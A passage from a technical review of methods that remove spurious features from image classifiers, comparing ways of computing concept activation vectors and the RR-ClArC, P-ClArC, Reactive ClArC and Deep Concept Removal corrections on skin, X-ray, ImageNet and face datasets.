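Pahde and colleagues repeated the comparison with more networks and rarer artefacts. They inserted timestamps into 1% of melanoma images and brightened 20% of the X-rays in one age group. They also generated cartoon birds in ten classes, each defined by a single part, such as a yellow beak of a certain shape, with all other parts chosen at random. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, on all three datasets, the pattern direction was significantly better aligned with the true direction than the support vector machine's direction was. The support vector machine's direction was better at separating images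 with the concept from those without it, as the cow example would suggest.

The alignment test favours the pattern direction by design. If the artefact is inserted at random, the difference between the two group means estimates the average change that insertion causes, and overall alignment treats that average change as the correct direction. But a penalty is supposed to target this same change, so the test measures the right thing for correction.

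The cartoon birds allowed a more independent test. Each class has only one valid feature, so an accurate model must depend on it, and the TCAV score for that feature should be far from 0.5. In VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, the score was as far from 0.5 as possible with pattern directions but closer with classifier directions, even though most of the classifiers were over 90% accurate on new images. In ResNet18, every type of direction gave the maximum distance. Pahde and colleagues attribute this to the network's sensitivity being spread over the whole image, which made noise in irrelevant regions matter less.

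They also penalised sensitivity along each direction and measured how much remained along the true one. For VGG16 and the brightened X-rays, the TCAV score's distance from 0.5 was 0.29 without a penalty, 0.24 or 0.25 with the classifier directions, and 0.14 with the pattern direction. In a vision transformer trained on the same X-rays, the pattern direction reduced the distance from 0.47 to 0.06, but logistic regression reduced it further, to 0.02. A support vector machine left it at 0.46.

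### A case where classifier directions worked better

Corbetta, Six Dijkstra and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *In-hoc Concept Representations to Regularise Deep Learning in Medical Imaging* (2025). Their method, LCRReg, adds a training term that encourages a network to use medically relevant concepts. On photographs of the retina, classifier directions gave the most reliable protection against spurious markers. On synthetic images of simple shapes, pattern directions produced significant gains, and the methods based on classifier boundaries did slightly worse.

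Corbetta and colleagues suggest that a direction that discriminates between images guides training better than one that describes the concept. This need not contradict the alignment results, because LCRReg promotes useful concepts, whereas a sensitivity penalty suppresses an unwanted one. Cancelling noise may be an advantage when promoting a concept. In the cow example, the noise direction (1, 1) is perpendicular to the classifier direction (−1, 1), so pulling activations towards the classifier direction would filter out the sharpness, while pulling them towards (0, 1) would keep some of it.

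The evidence for this explanation is thin. The retina results are averages over five runs, some of the concept representations were used with different loss terms, and Corbetta and colleagues did not compare their directions with a measured true direction. The pattern direction remains the better default for a sensitivity penalty.

### Which images to compare

The pattern direction cancels only noise that is unrelated to the concept. Anything that tends to appear with the concept becomes part of the direction, so it is important to take both sets of images from the same class, as Delzer and Bender do.

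The 1,000 cow and camel photographs show how large this error can be. Suppose a₁ is 1 for a cow and 0 for a camel, and a₂ is 1 for grass and 0 for sand. Of the 500 grass photographs, 490 show cows, so the mean of the grass photographs is (0.98, 1). The mean of the sand photographs is (0.02, 0). The pattern direction is the difference, (0.96, 1), which contains almost as much "cow" as "grass". Removing it from the head (2, 3) leaves weights of about (−0.46, 0.44), so a cow's shape counts against the label "cow". Comparing cows on grass with cows on sand gives (0, 1). A classifier would also have avoided this particular error, since a₂ alone separates grass from sand.

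Computing the difference within one class is less reliable when exceptions are rare. If most of the ten cows on sand were photographed on the same beach, the direction would also represent the sea. The developer could also compute the difference separately for cows and camels and average the two, which uses both small groups of exceptions without mixing the classes.

### Errors in the confounder labels

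Random labelling errors do little harm to a pattern direction. If a share p of the images labelled "grass" contain no grass but are otherwise typical, the difference between the means shrinks to (1 − p) times its correct length and keeps its orientation. Pahde and colleagues tested this by labelling more and more clean skin images as having a timestamp. The pattern direction stayed accurate while the classifier directions quickly got worse. The pattern direction also stayed more accurate when they reduced the number of images known to contain the artefact.

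Systematic errors are more harmful. If an annotator overlooks grass in blurred photographs, the blurred grass photograph in the table above gets the label "no grass". The pattern direction then becomes (1.33, 2), which has a large sharpness component and a cosine of only 0.83 with the true direction. Labels from heatmap clustering could cause a similar error, because they partly reflect what the model used.

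In *Debiasing Concept-Based Explanations with Causal Analysis*, Bahadori and Heckerman (2020) studied concept labels that a hidden factor distorts in this way. Of 312 concepts in a set of bird photographs, 112 were easier to predict from the photograph than from the species, which could indicate noise or a hidden factor that affects both the photograph and the label. In simulations, the resulting bias did not disappear with more samples.

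Their remedy is to replace each concept label with the value expected for the image's class, assuming that the hidden factor is independent of the class. They suggest using it for TCAV as well. This makes sense for concepts that legitimately describe a class, but it would be counterproductive for spurious ones. Every cow photograph would get a grass label of 0.98 and every camel photograph 0.02, so the resulting direction would separate cows from camels. Within a single class, all the labels would be identical, so there would be no direction to compute. For spurious concepts, a developer has to correct the labels directly.

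### Entanglement, location and layer

Even accurate labels can produce a CAV that represents more than the concept it is named for. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) describe a CAV as entangled with a second concept if images containing that concept score higher along the CAV than images that lack it. For example, if most of the striped examples are red, the CAV for "striped" may also respond to red. The paper recommends comparing the CAVs of related concepts to see whether their similarities make sense. In a skin cancer task, it found that entanglement made the TCAV results uninterpretable and that the choice of negative examples could substantially change what a CAV meant.

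Better examples can fix entanglement that comes from the choice of images, but not entanglement in the network itself, where the true directions of two concepts overlap. To address the first kind, Corbetta and colleagues pasted patches of diseased retina into healthy images to make positive examples, and patches of healthy retina to make negative ones, so that both sets contained the same kind of editing.

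A CAV can also encode where a concept appears in an image. Nicolson and colleagues showed that a CAV trained on examples with stripes on one side can represent stripes on that side. This is harmless for a timestamp that is always in the same corner. For a ruler that may lie anywhere in a skin image, the examples should cover many positions.

The choice of layer matters because a direction in one layer generally has no exact equivalent in another. A CAV represents a concept as one fixed shift in the activations, but later layers are nonlinear, so they turn that shift into different changes for different images. Nicolson and colleagues therefore advise computing CAVs in several layers. Dreyer and colleagues used the last convolutional layer, where they thought concepts were most likely to be separate, but they consider the best layer for correction an open question.

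Choosing the layer where a classifier detects the concept most accurately has the same flaw as choosing the direction by classifier accuracy. If the artefact can be inserted into images, the developer can measure alignment in each layer instead. There is no equally direct check for a concept such as gender, which nobody can simply add to a photograph.

### How stable is a CAV?

A CAV also depends on which images are in the sample. In simulations by Pahde and colleagues, a support vector machine's direction changed with the random seed when the two groups overlapped, while the pattern direction stayed close to the true direction.

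More data does not necessarily stabilise the TCAV score. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) measured the score's variance across repeated runs for the concepts "striped", "zigzagged" and "dotted". The variance fell at first as the number of random comparison images grew, then levelled off in many settings. The suggested cause is a set of borderline images whose sensitivities are so close to zero that small changes in the CAV can flip their sign. The score counts only signs, so an image stops counting towards it when its sensitivity moves from 0.01 to −0.01. This can continue even when the CAV has almost stopped varying.

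Nicolson and colleagues do not think the weaknesses they found are a reason to abandon CAVs. The borderline images are less of a problem for debiasing than for auditing, because the squared penalty is close to zero for them and they barely affect training. But they can make the TCAV score an unreliable measure of whether the training worked.

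## The RR-ClArC penalty on medical, object and face images

A developer who has a direction for the spurious concept can add the model's sensitivity along that direction to the training loss. The clearest example is Right Reason Class Artifact Compensation (RR-ClArC), which Dreyer and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2024. It takes a network that already relies on an artefact and trains it for a few more epochs (passes through the training data) with the CAV penalty from the medical comparison. "Right Reason" refers to the pixel penalty of Ross and colleagues, and "Class Artifact Compensation" to an older family of corrections that change the activations directly.

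### Why marking pixels fails for brightness

In the pixel penalty, a mask A has an entry of 1 for each pixel that ought not to matter and 0 for the others. For an image with pixels x_d and predicted class probabilities p_k, the penalty is

Σ_d (A_d × ∂/∂x_d Σ_k log p_k)²

The loss penalizes the network when changing a marked pixel would change the predictions. Ross and colleagues used the logarithms of the probabilities because these worked best in practice. A probability near 1 hardly changes when the input does, so its gradient can be tiny even if the network relies heavily on a marked pixel.

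The method works well when people can say which inputs are irrelevant. On the digits with a grey square in the corner, the penalty restored the network's accuracy to about 96%, the same as on ordinary digits. Another test added four measurements of iris flowers to medical records of breast tumours, so that the flower measurements also predicted the diagnosis. An ordinary network's accuracy fell from 92% to 81% when the flower measurements were removed from the test data. With the penalty, removing them barely changed the accuracy.

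A small number of marked images may be enough. Ross and colleagues made tiny images that a network could classify by either of two rules, one of which used the corner pixels. Marking the corners in about 5% of the images made the network switch to the other rule. When every training batch included marked images, only 50 marked images (0.2% of the dataset) were needed.

A brightness shift, like a colour cast, requires a mask over the whole image, and the penalty can then favour a network that relies on brightness over one that ignores it. Suppose one network detects edges by computing 3x₁ − 3x₂ from two neighbouring pixels, and another measures only brightness by computing x₁ + x₂. If both pixels become brighter by 1, the first output stays the same and the second rises by 2. But with both pixels masked, the penalty is 3² + (−3)² = 18 for the first network and 1² + 1² = 2 for the second.

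The penalty should instead apply to the effect of raising both pixels together, which is the dot product of the gradient with (1, 1). This is 0 for the edge detector and 2 for the brightness detector. A developer could write down such a direction in pixels for uniform brightness. No single change to the pixels represents a collar, because collars vary in shape, colour and position, but a deeper layer may respond to all of them in a similar way.

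*Closing the Loop with Concept Regularization* (Posada-Moreno and Trimpe, 2024) keeps the marked regions but automates the marking. Its method, CoRe, extracts concepts from a trained network and locates them in each image. A person specifies once which concepts are unwanted, and CoRe then penalises the input gradient wherever they appear. In photographs of metal castings, the network was meant to detect pinholes but also relied on a red mark and the halo around it. After the researchers retrained the final part of the network, the importance score of the mark fell from 0.44 to 0.04 and that of the halo from 1.00 to 0.00, while the score for pinholes rose from 0.81 to 1.00. They did not report whether the network classified castings more accurately. CoRe still requires each unwanted concept to have a location in the image, so it does not solve the brightness problem.

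### The loss and the class vector

RR-ClArC replaces the pixels with the activations a(x) of a chosen layer, and the mask with a CAV v. For a head h with one output, the penalty is

L(x) = (∇h(a(x)) · v)²

This is the squared conceptual sensitivity from the general training objective.

An artefact may affect the score of each class differently. RR-ClArC therefore has a *class vector* m, with one entry per class, that determines how the sensitivities are combined. If Sᵢ is the sensitivity of the score for class i, the penalty becomes

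L(x) = (∇[m · h(a(x))] · v)² = (Σᵢ mᵢSᵢ)²

If every entry of m is set to 1 to correct all classes, opposite effects can cancel. Suppose each unit of grass raises the cow score by 3 and lowers the camel score by 3. These effects sum to zero, so there is no penalty. Yet each unit widens the gap between the scores by 6, and the predicted probabilities depend only on this gap.

To avoid this, Dreyer and colleagues set each entry of m randomly to 1 or −1, choosing anew for each image. In the cow example, the two signs agree half the time, giving a penalty of 0, and differ half the time, giving 6² = 36. The average is 18, which equals 3² + (−3)². In general, the average penalty over random signs is the sum of the squared sensitivities, because the products of different classes' sensitivities cancel out. Opposite sensitivities in different classes therefore no longer offset each other in the average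 penalty, and each image still requires only one gradient calculation. With VGG-16, random signs gave slightly better corrections than setting all the entries to 1.

A developer can also set one entry to 1 and the rest to 0, which penalises the artefact's effect on a single class.

### Training with a frozen feature extractor

The full procedure has five steps:

1. Train the network as usual, or take one that someone has already trained.
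2. Label which images of the affected class contain the artefact.
3. Compute the CAV from the activations of these images and of images without the artefact from the same class.
4. Freeze the weights of the feature extractor, meaning all layers up to and including the one where the CAV was computed.
5. Train the remaining layers on the task loss plus λ times the penalty.

Dreyer and colleagues kept only the strongest response in the image from each filter of the last convolutional layer. The CAV therefore had one entry per filter and did not record where the artefact was. They used pattern directions and trained for ten epochs.

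The feature extractor has to stay fixed because a CAV only represents the artefact in the activations it was computed from. In the cow example, a₁ stands for shape, a₂ stands for grass and the CAV is (0, 1). If training could change the feature extractor, it might swap the two, so that a₁ stood for grass. A head with weights (3, 0) would then have no sensitivity along (0, 1) and incur no penalty, but each unit of grass would still add 3 points to the cow score.

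Because the earlier layers are frozen, the corrected network still encodes the artefact, and the head can only learn to ignore it using features that those layers already provide. If they never learned to represent the shape of a cow well, the penalty cannot improve that representation. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that developers could unfreeze the network afterwards and train it further on clean data.

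### Four datasets and three networks

The experiments used three convolutional image networks, VGG-16, ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0. The researchers inserted an artefact into one class of three datasets and used an existing bias in the fourth:

| Dataset | Task | Artefact | Share of the affected class |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC 2019, 25,331 skin images | Eight types of lesion | Hidden bit pattern | 8% of melanomas (12.5% for ResNet-18) |
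| Bone Age, 12,611 hand X-rays | Five age bands | Extra brightness | 20% of ages 92–137 months |
| ImageNet, 1.3 million photographs | 1,000 kinds of object | Timestamp | 50% of tench, a fish |
| CelebA, about 33,500 portraits | Blond hair or not | Collar, already in the data | 6% of blond portraits |

The hidden pattern encodes a text message in the last two or three bits of each colour value. Overwriting the last three bits of 200 gives at most 207, so people can barely see the difference. The brightness artefact moves every pixel 30% of the way to white. In CelebA, collars are rare in portraits of blond people, so the networks learned to treat a collar as evidence against blond hair.

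The timestamp bias was stronger than it appears from the table. Dreyer and colleagues also stamped 0.1% of the images from all classes and labelled them "tench" during training, to make the networks more sensitive to the timestamp. These images encouraged the networks to rely on the timestamp over the fish.

The next table shows accuracy on test images that all contain the artefact, not worst group accuracy. A-ClArC adds the artefact's direction to the activations during further training, and P-ClArC is the projection method. The last column shows accuracy on clean images before and after RR-ClArC. The uncorrected networks also had ten extra epochs, so extra training alone does not explain the improvements.

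| Network and artefact | Uncorrected | Pixel penalty | A-ClArC | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | Clean images, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, hidden bits | 34.9% | 42.8% | 49.5% | 49.0% | 57.0% | 76.2% → 74.3% |
| VGG-16, brightness | 49.8% | 49.8% | 69.0% | 77.4% | 77.7% | 78.8% → 78.8% |
| VGG-16, timestamp | 43.5% | 49.6% | 60.9% | 62.6% | 62.6% | 68.7% → 68.5% |
| ResNet-18, hidden bits | 56.8% | 61.1% | 65.0% | 59.9% | 71.2% | 81.8% → 78.5% |
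| ResNet-18, brightness | 46.3% | 47.9% | 57.4% | 70.7% | 74.2% | 75.1% → 71.1% |
| ResNet-18, collar | 58.3% | 74.7% | 62.9% | 64.4% | 75.3% | 96.8% → 95.8% |
| EfficientNet-B0, brightness | 44.3% | 49.6% | 54.2% | 35.1% | 70.3% | 78.2% → 77.6% |
| EfficientNet-B0, collar | 58.3% | 75.6% | 60.6% | 55.0% | 77.6% | 96.6% → 92.0% |

For ResNet-18 on skin images, RR-ClArC raised accuracy on images with the hidden pattern by 14.4 percentage points and lowered accuracy on clean images by 3.3. If these accuracies hold in use, the corrected network makes fewer errors overall when more than about 19% of images contain the pattern. Dreyer and colleagues expect some loss on clean images because of entanglement.

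The paper overstates its results when it reports that RR-ClArC outperformed all its competitors on images with the artefact. P-ClArC matched it at 62.6% for VGG-16 and the timestamp, with nearly the same clean accuracy. In seven of the twelve combinations of network and dataset, RR-ClArC was at most two points ahead of the best rival. For collars, the standard errors were about two to three points, so leads that small could easily be noise.

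RR-ClArC's five larger leads, from 2.8 to 16.1 points, were all for brightness or hidden bits, which cover the whole image. When the researchers applied the pixel penalty to VGG-16 and the bright X-rays, the best strength in validation was only 0.05, and accuracy stayed at 49.8%. For timestamps and collars, at least one older method did about as well as RR-ClArC in every network, though not always the same one.

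#### Sensitivity after the correction

In VGG-16, the TCAV score ended up between 0.49 and 0.54 on the four datasets, close to its ideal value of 0.5. ResNet-18's scores were further from 0.5 for hidden bits (0.76), brightness (0.39) and collars (0.61).

These scores overstate the remaining sensitivity. For hidden bits in ResNet-18, the average size of the sensitivity fell by about 99%, even though 76% of the remaining sensitivities were positive. RR-ClArC left the smallest average sensitivity in every combination except VGG-16 with timestamps, where P-ClArC's was slightly smaller.

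As in the medical experiments, low sensitivity did not always mean that the network ignored the artefact. In EfficientNet-B0, the average sensitivity to collars fell to 0.00 (rounded), but the collar's share of the total relevance in heatmaps fell only from 26.1% to 21.3%. The pixel penalty reduced this share to 14.3%. The network probably still used parts of the collar that the CAV did not represent.

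Heatmaps can also be misleading. For VGG-16 and the timestamp, the pixel penalty left less relevance on the artefact than RR-ClArC did (6.8% against 8.7%), but accuracy on images with a timestamp was 13 points lower.

### Removing a timestamp for one class only

A concept can be spurious for one class and useful for another. A timestamp is not evidence that a photograph shows a tench, but its digits resemble those on a digital clock. A correction that makes the network ignore digits for every class could make it worse at recognising clocks.

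Dreyer and colleagues tested this by inserting timestamps into images from every ImageNet class and selecting the 20 classes whose scores rose most. For VGG-16, these included "digital clock", "scoreboard", "menu" and "web site". A-ClArC and P-ClArC both lowered accuracy on clean images of the selected classes. RR-ClArC left it almost unchanged when the class vector covered only "tench". When they applied RR-ClArC to all classes, it lowered accuracy about as much as the other two methods, so the benefit came from the class vector.

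The pixel penalty also spared the selected classes when the researchers limited it to "tench". Both RR-ClArC and the pixel penalty can therefore make a class-specific correction for a timestamp, whose location is known. RR-ClArC has the advantage for artefacts without a location.

If only one class is corrected, a timestamp can still change the prediction by raising the scores of other classes, because the network chooses the class with the highest score. Suppose a photograph of a tench gets 5 points for "tench" and 4 for "web site", and a timestamp adds 2 points to "web site". Even if the "tench" score no longer responds to timestamps, the network predicts "web site", by 6 points to 5. A developer who expects timestamps on all kinds of photographs may have to correct more classes and accept some loss of accuracy on clocks and scoreboards.

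### Choosing the direction and the strength

The choice of CAV made a significant difference. With VGG-16 on the three datasets with inserted artefacts, RR-ClArC restored the most accuracy with pattern directions, which also aligned best with the true direction. Alignment therefore seems to matter for both making the correction and measuring it.

The strength λ is harder to set. Dreyer and colleagues tried values from 50 to 10¹² and chose among them using validation data. The best values they list range from 10⁸ for VGG-16 on hand X-rays to 5 × 10¹¹ for EfficientNet-B0 on the same images, so a value that works for one network can be thousands of times too small for another. The values are so large and vary so much because the penalty depends on the scale of the activations, the CAV and the gradients.

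When λ was large enough to reduce accuracy on images with the artefact, the heatmaps for skin images and X-rays no longer made sense. Stronger penalties had most of their effect after one epoch, while weaker ones needed more. With very strong penalties, each further epoch reduced accuracy.

Ordinary validation data can be a poor guide to λ because, as Ross and colleagues point out, a network may score better by continuing to use a bias that the validation images share with the training images. Their rule of thumb, which does not depend on validation accuracy, is to keep the task loss and the penalty at similar sizes. Being wrong by a factor of ten made little difference, but they used small networks with pixel penalties. With RR-ClArC, a developer who can insert the artefact can choose λ more directly, by adding the artefact to validation images of every class and picking the value that best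 balances performance on those images and clean ones.

The exact form of the penalty mattered less. In tests with VGG-16, using the absolute value or a cosine instead of the square made no significant difference. Using log-probabilities, as Ross and colleagues did, was less stable than using raw scores. Log-probabilities improved clean accuracy on hand X-rays but failed to remove the timestamp bias on ImageNet.

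### Training time

RR-ClArC increased VGG-16's training time by about 20%, compared with 73% for the pixel penalty. Both methods need a gradient to compute the loss, but the pixel penalty traces it through the whole network to the image, while RR-ClArC stops at the layer with the CAV.

The 20% is an average of increases of 2% for hand X-rays, 3% for skin images, 10% for ImageNet and 67% for CelebA. The gap between the methods was much larger for EfficientNet-B0. On skin images, an epoch took 105 seconds with ordinary training, 108 with RR-ClArC and 1,383 with the pixel penalty. These times do not include labelling the artefact, computing the CAV or trying different values of λ.

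### Later uses

The 2024 experiments used only convolutional networks, and most of the artefacts they tested had been inserted into the images. Pahde and colleagues have since included RR-ClArC in their cycle of finding and correcting biases in medical models. They preferred corrections that need little or no training because developers may repeat the cycle many times and often cannot retrain the whole network each time. They also applied the method to heart recordings, using a one-dimensional residual network, so it is not limited to images.

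In their comparison, described earlier, RR-ClArC worked well for convolutional networks but barely helped the vision transformer. The method can run on any network with accessible activations, as originally claimed, but it doesn't always help much. Delzer and Bender re-tested it in 2026 with far fewer exceptions to the bias, as a later section describes.

### When the gradient is zero but the artefact still matters

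Because RR-ClArC penalises the gradient, it misses effects that appear only after a larger step. The earlier example, a term that is zero until a₂ passes 1 and then rises, can be written as the head ReLU(a₂ − 1). For a clean image with a₂ = 0, the penalty is zero, but an artefact that adds 3 to a₂ raises the output from 0 to 2.

An image that already contains the artefact has a₂ = 3, where the gradient is 1, so the penalty detects the problem there. With other heads it is the other way round:

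| Head | Sensitivity at a₂ = 0 | Sensitivity at a₂ = 3 | Effect of the artefact |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(a₂ − 1) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| min(a₂, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| min(ReLU(a₂ − 1), 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The second head responds to a small amount of the artefact and then levels off, so the dependence shows only on clean images. The developer should therefore compute the penalty on training images both with and without the artefact. This can be a problem when the artefact is rare. If it appears in 8% of one of eight equally large classes, only 1% of all images contain it. For the first head, the average penalty is then 0.01 instead of 1, so λ has to be 100 times larger to have the same effect. Showing the network these images more often would avoid this.

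The third head changes only while a₂ is between 1 and 2, so the penalty is zero for both kinds of image. To detect this dependence, the developer has to compute the sensitivity in between. With a CAV v = (0, 1), the total effect of the artefact is

h(a + 3v) − h(a) = ∫₀³ S(a + uv) du

The change in the output is the sum of the sensitivities at all points along the path from the clean activations to those with the artefact. A developer could therefore compute the penalty at random points on this path, or directly penalise the difference between the outputs at its two ends. Dreyer and colleagues computed the penalty only at the activations of the training images.

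*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated the same weakness in pixel penalties. The researchers trained a small network on points in a plane, where only the horizontal position was supposed to matter, and penalised the gradient in the vertical direction. The boundary between the classes was vertical near every training point, as intended, but it curved in between, so a point could change class by moving up or down. The boundary became straight only when they also forced the whole function to be very smooth, which can reduce accuracy by preventing the network from learning fine distinctions.

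They also proved a version of this for Gaussian processes, a type of model that is easier to analyse. Even if the gradient for an irrelevant feature is zero at every training point, changing the feature by δ can still change the output, and their lower bound on that change grows with δ. The bound becomes small only if the function is very smooth.

Their alternative is to change the irrelevant features during training and require the network to keep giving the right answer. For an image x with mask A, this adds the term

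max loss(x + ε ⊙ A), with every entry of ε between −κ and κ

where ⊙ multiplies the lists entry by entry and κ limits the size of the changes. This tests finite steps, but finding the most harmful change is difficult when there are many irrelevant features. The best results came from combining these changes with the gradient penalty, which reduced the error rate by 20% to 90% compared with the best earlier method.

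The difficulty with many features should be smaller for a CAV, which has only one direction to search. A-ClArC already takes finite steps of this kind by adding the artefact to the activations during training, but it was less accurate than RR-ClArC on images with the artefact in all twelve combinations of network and dataset. The limits of the gradient therefore do not seem to have been the main obstacle in those convolutional networks.

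They may matter more in the vision transformer that Pahde and colleagues corrected, which still misclassified most images with a black circle after its measured sensitivity had vanished. A developer could look for the reason by moving the activations along the CAV as far as the circle moves them. If the output changes, it depends on the CAV in a way the gradient did not measure, and if it doesn't, the circle is affecting the output through another direction.

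## Projecting the concept out of the activations

RR-ClArC changes how the head responds to the activations. A developer can instead change the activations that reach the head. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2019) introduced the two older ClArC methods, which both take this approach. P-ClArC ("projective") removes the artefact from every image's activations at prediction time. A-ClArC ("augmentative") adds it to the activations of images from every class during further training.

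### P-ClArC and A-ClArC

For P-ClArC, the developer computes a CAV v, scales it to length 1 and averages the activations of clean images to get a reference point z. At every prediction, the activations a then become

a′ = a − v (v · (a − z))

The dot product measures how far the image's activations lie from the clean average along the CAV, and the subtraction removes that distance. If the grass direction is (0, 1) and clean photographs average 0.2 along that direction, activations of (1, 3) become (1, 0.2).

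The method assumes that all other concepts lie in directions perpendicular to v, so that the activations of clean images hardly vary along v. If this holds, the projection leaves those activations almost unchanged.

A-ClArC uses the same formula, but z is the average of images that contain the artefact. The developer freezes the layers up to the CAV, applies the formula to about half of the activations, chosen at random across all classes, and trains the remaining layers. Camels then appear on grass as often as cows do, so grass no longer helps the model tell them apart.

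Anders and colleagues first tested this idea on handwritten digits, colouring 20% of the images of one digit. When they coloured the whole test set, the accuracy of some networks fell from about 99% to 10%, the level of random guessing. Further training with the colour spread over all digits restored accuracy to almost 99%. Because they coloured the images directly, this test supports spreading the artefact across classes but provides little evidence about CAVs.

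Anders and colleagues tested P-ClArC on skin images in which coloured plasters appear only beside harmless moles. When they added the plaster CAV to the activations of a deep layer, the average probability of the correct class fell from 0.97 to 0.11, and the average probability of the "mole" class rose from 0.51 to 0.94. P-ClArC brought the averages back to 0.96 and 0.52. This recovery is weaker evidence than it looks, because projecting out a vector cancels any movement along it, whatever the vector represents. Anders and colleagues recognised this problem and also checked heatmaps, which showed that the plasters had become less relevant and the moles more relevant.

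A CAV computed from one class may not work for another. In a network that classified faces by gender, shirt collars counted as evidence for "male". With a collar CAV computed from portraits of men, P-ClArC reduced the collar's relevance in those portraits, but it also suppressed uncovered ears, which often appear with collars. In portraits of women, the collar's relevance did not fall reliably and sometimes rose.

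### How projection relates to the penalty

For a linear head w · a + b, projecting the activations is the same as changing the weights. Substituting a′ for a gives

w · a′ + b = (w − (w · v)v) · a + constant

The effective weights are w′ = w − (w · v)v. Their sensitivity to the concept is w′ · v = w · v − w · v = 0, since v has length 1.

This is also the smallest change that makes the sensitivity zero. If weights u satisfy u · v = 0, then (w − u) · v = w · v, so u must be at least |w · v| away from w. The projected weights are exactly that far away.

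A sensitivity penalty goes part of the way. Suppose training only had to balance staying close to the old weights against the penalty, by minimising ‖u − w‖² + λ(u · v)². The solution is

u = w − λ/(1 + λ) × (w · v)v

This divides the sensitivity by 1 + λ, as in the earlier example with a single grass weight, and the solution approaches the projection as λ grows.

Training minimises the task loss rather than the distance from the old weights, so the other weights can adjust. In the earlier photographs of cows, grass t raises only the second activation and sharpness n raises both, so a = (n, t + n). A head with weights (2, 3) outputs 5n + 3t. Projecting out (0, 1) leaves 2n, which removes the response to grass but also three fifths of the response to sharpness. If (2, 3) was the best fit by squared error, training with a very strong penalty ends at (5, 0) and keeps the full 5n. This helps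 if the response to sharpness is useful, but on biased data training could just as well increase the weight of another spurious feature, such as a fence around the pasture.

Projection also affects all classes, because they share the same activations, so a developer cannot limit it to one class as with RR-ClArC.

Projection has a clear advantage with a nonlinear head because it holds the component along v constant. The output then cannot respond to that component, even when the gradient is zero at every training image. But the choice of reference point z matters more than in a linear head, where z only changes the constant term. In the head ReLU(a₁ + a₂ − 2), fixing the grass activation a₂ at 0 makes the network ignore the animal's shape until a₁ exceeds 2, while fixing a₂ at 2 makes it respond to any positive a₁.

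With either method, the developer has to keep the earlier layers frozen during any further training, or the concept may move to a direction that the CAV does not cover.

### Correcting only when necessary

*Reactive Model Correction* (Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how projection can harm predictions on clean images. A network may recognise horses partly by the hurdles they jump over. Suppressing the hurdle direction can also weaken the network's representation of stripes, which it needs to tell zebras from horses.

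Reactive ClArC first runs the network as usual and then checks a condition, such as whether the predicted class is associated with the artefact or whether a linear classifier detects the artefact in the activations. If the image meets the condition, the method projects out the artefact and runs the head again. Otherwise, it keeps the original prediction. The detector uses a classifier direction and the projection uses a pattern direction, because each kind of CAV is better suited to that task.

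To remove several artefacts at once, the method puts their CAVs into the columns of a matrix V and computes

a′ = a − V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ(a − z)

The inverse accounts for overlap between the CAVs, so that the method does not subtract a shared component twice.

Bareeva and colleagues corrected networks for plasters, pen marks and reflections in skin images. The table gives accuracy on clean images and on test images to which they had added a reflection:

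| Network and test images | Uncorrected | Always project (P-ClArC) | Class condition | Detector condition | Both conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, clean | 83.3% | 61.0% | 83.3% | 83.0% | 83.0% |
| ResNet18, reflection | 50.1% | 45.1% | 59.5% | 46.2% | 50.3% |
| VGG16, clean | 79.5% | 63.8% | 78.2% | 79.2% | 79.2% |
| VGG16, reflection | 20.1% | 56.8% | 47.7% | 27.6% | 27.4% |
| EfficientNet-B0, clean | 85.3% | 51.5% | 78.6% | 83.5% | 84.4% |
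| EfficientNet-B0, reflection | 57.9% | 51.7% | 65.7% | 59.8% | 63.0% |

P-ClArC lowered performance on clean images by 16 to 34 percentage points, and Reactive ClArC avoided most of that loss. On images with reflections, Reactive ClArC's benefit depended on the condition. In VGG16, correcting every image worked about twice as well as relying on the detector, which probably missed many of the added reflections. Only the class condition clearly helped in all three networks.

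The damage from constant projection grows with the number of artefacts. On computer-generated images of ten kinds of bird, with ten background objects as artefacts, P-ClArC reduced clean accuracy from 87–93% to 4–11%, which is about the level of guessing. Reactive ClArC with both conditions kept it at 83–93%. The directions for the objects and the birds overlapped heavily, with cosine similarities of up to 0.90 in EfficientNet-B0.

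A corrected model can have high clean accuracy and still be biased. In another test, Bareeva and colleagues put a green box into a third of the training images of one kind of bird and labelled those images as the other kind. Correction with the detector condition raised ResNet18's accuracy on images with the box from 12.1% to 97.0%, and clean accuracy was still 97.6%. In VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, projecting out one direction did not improve accuracy on images with the box in any version of the method. Even when the condition works perfectly, the projection can remove useful features from images that contain the artefact.

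### Training the network against concept classifiers

In *Deep Concept Removal*, Klochkov, Ton and colleagues (2023) train the whole network and keep recomputing the CAV as the activations change, so the correction still applies if training moves the concept to a new direction. They define the concept with a separate set of images, some with the concept and some without, so the training images need no confounder labels.

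At each chosen layer k, they fit a logistic regression that separates the two sets of concept images. Its weight vector v*ₖ depends on the network's own weights W. The training objective is

total loss = task loss + γ Σₖ ‖v*ₖ(W)‖²

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. If a layer contains no linear information about the concept, the regression has nothing to use and its weights are zero. The network could also shrink these weights just by making its activations larger, so Klochkov and colleagues normalise the activations first. Unlike a sensitivity penalty, this term discourages the network from encoding the concept at all, whether or not the head uses it.

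To decide which layers to include, Klochkov and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits with stripes in the background, where the angle of the stripes indicated the digit, and tested them on digits without stripes. Applying the penalty only to the last layer before the output produced accuracy of up to 98% in two networks but 84% in a third. In the third network, the final convolution compressed about 14,000 activations into 3,000, which may have mixed the stripes with the digit's shape. Adding the widest middle layer to the penalty raised accuracy to about 98%. The researchers therefore recommend penalising the layers just before the network narrows. Defining the stripes with pictures of letters instead of digits lowered accuracy by only about three percentage points.

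They also measured worst group accuracy on four datasets. Group DRO, the comparison method from Sagawa and colleagues, uses group labels in training to reduce the error of the worst group:

| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | Coloured digits | Striped digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.7% | 85.5% | 0.2% | 93.0% |
| Deep Concept Removal | 83.9% | 68.2% | 57.4% | 96.5% |
| Group DRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 72.7% | 96.0% |

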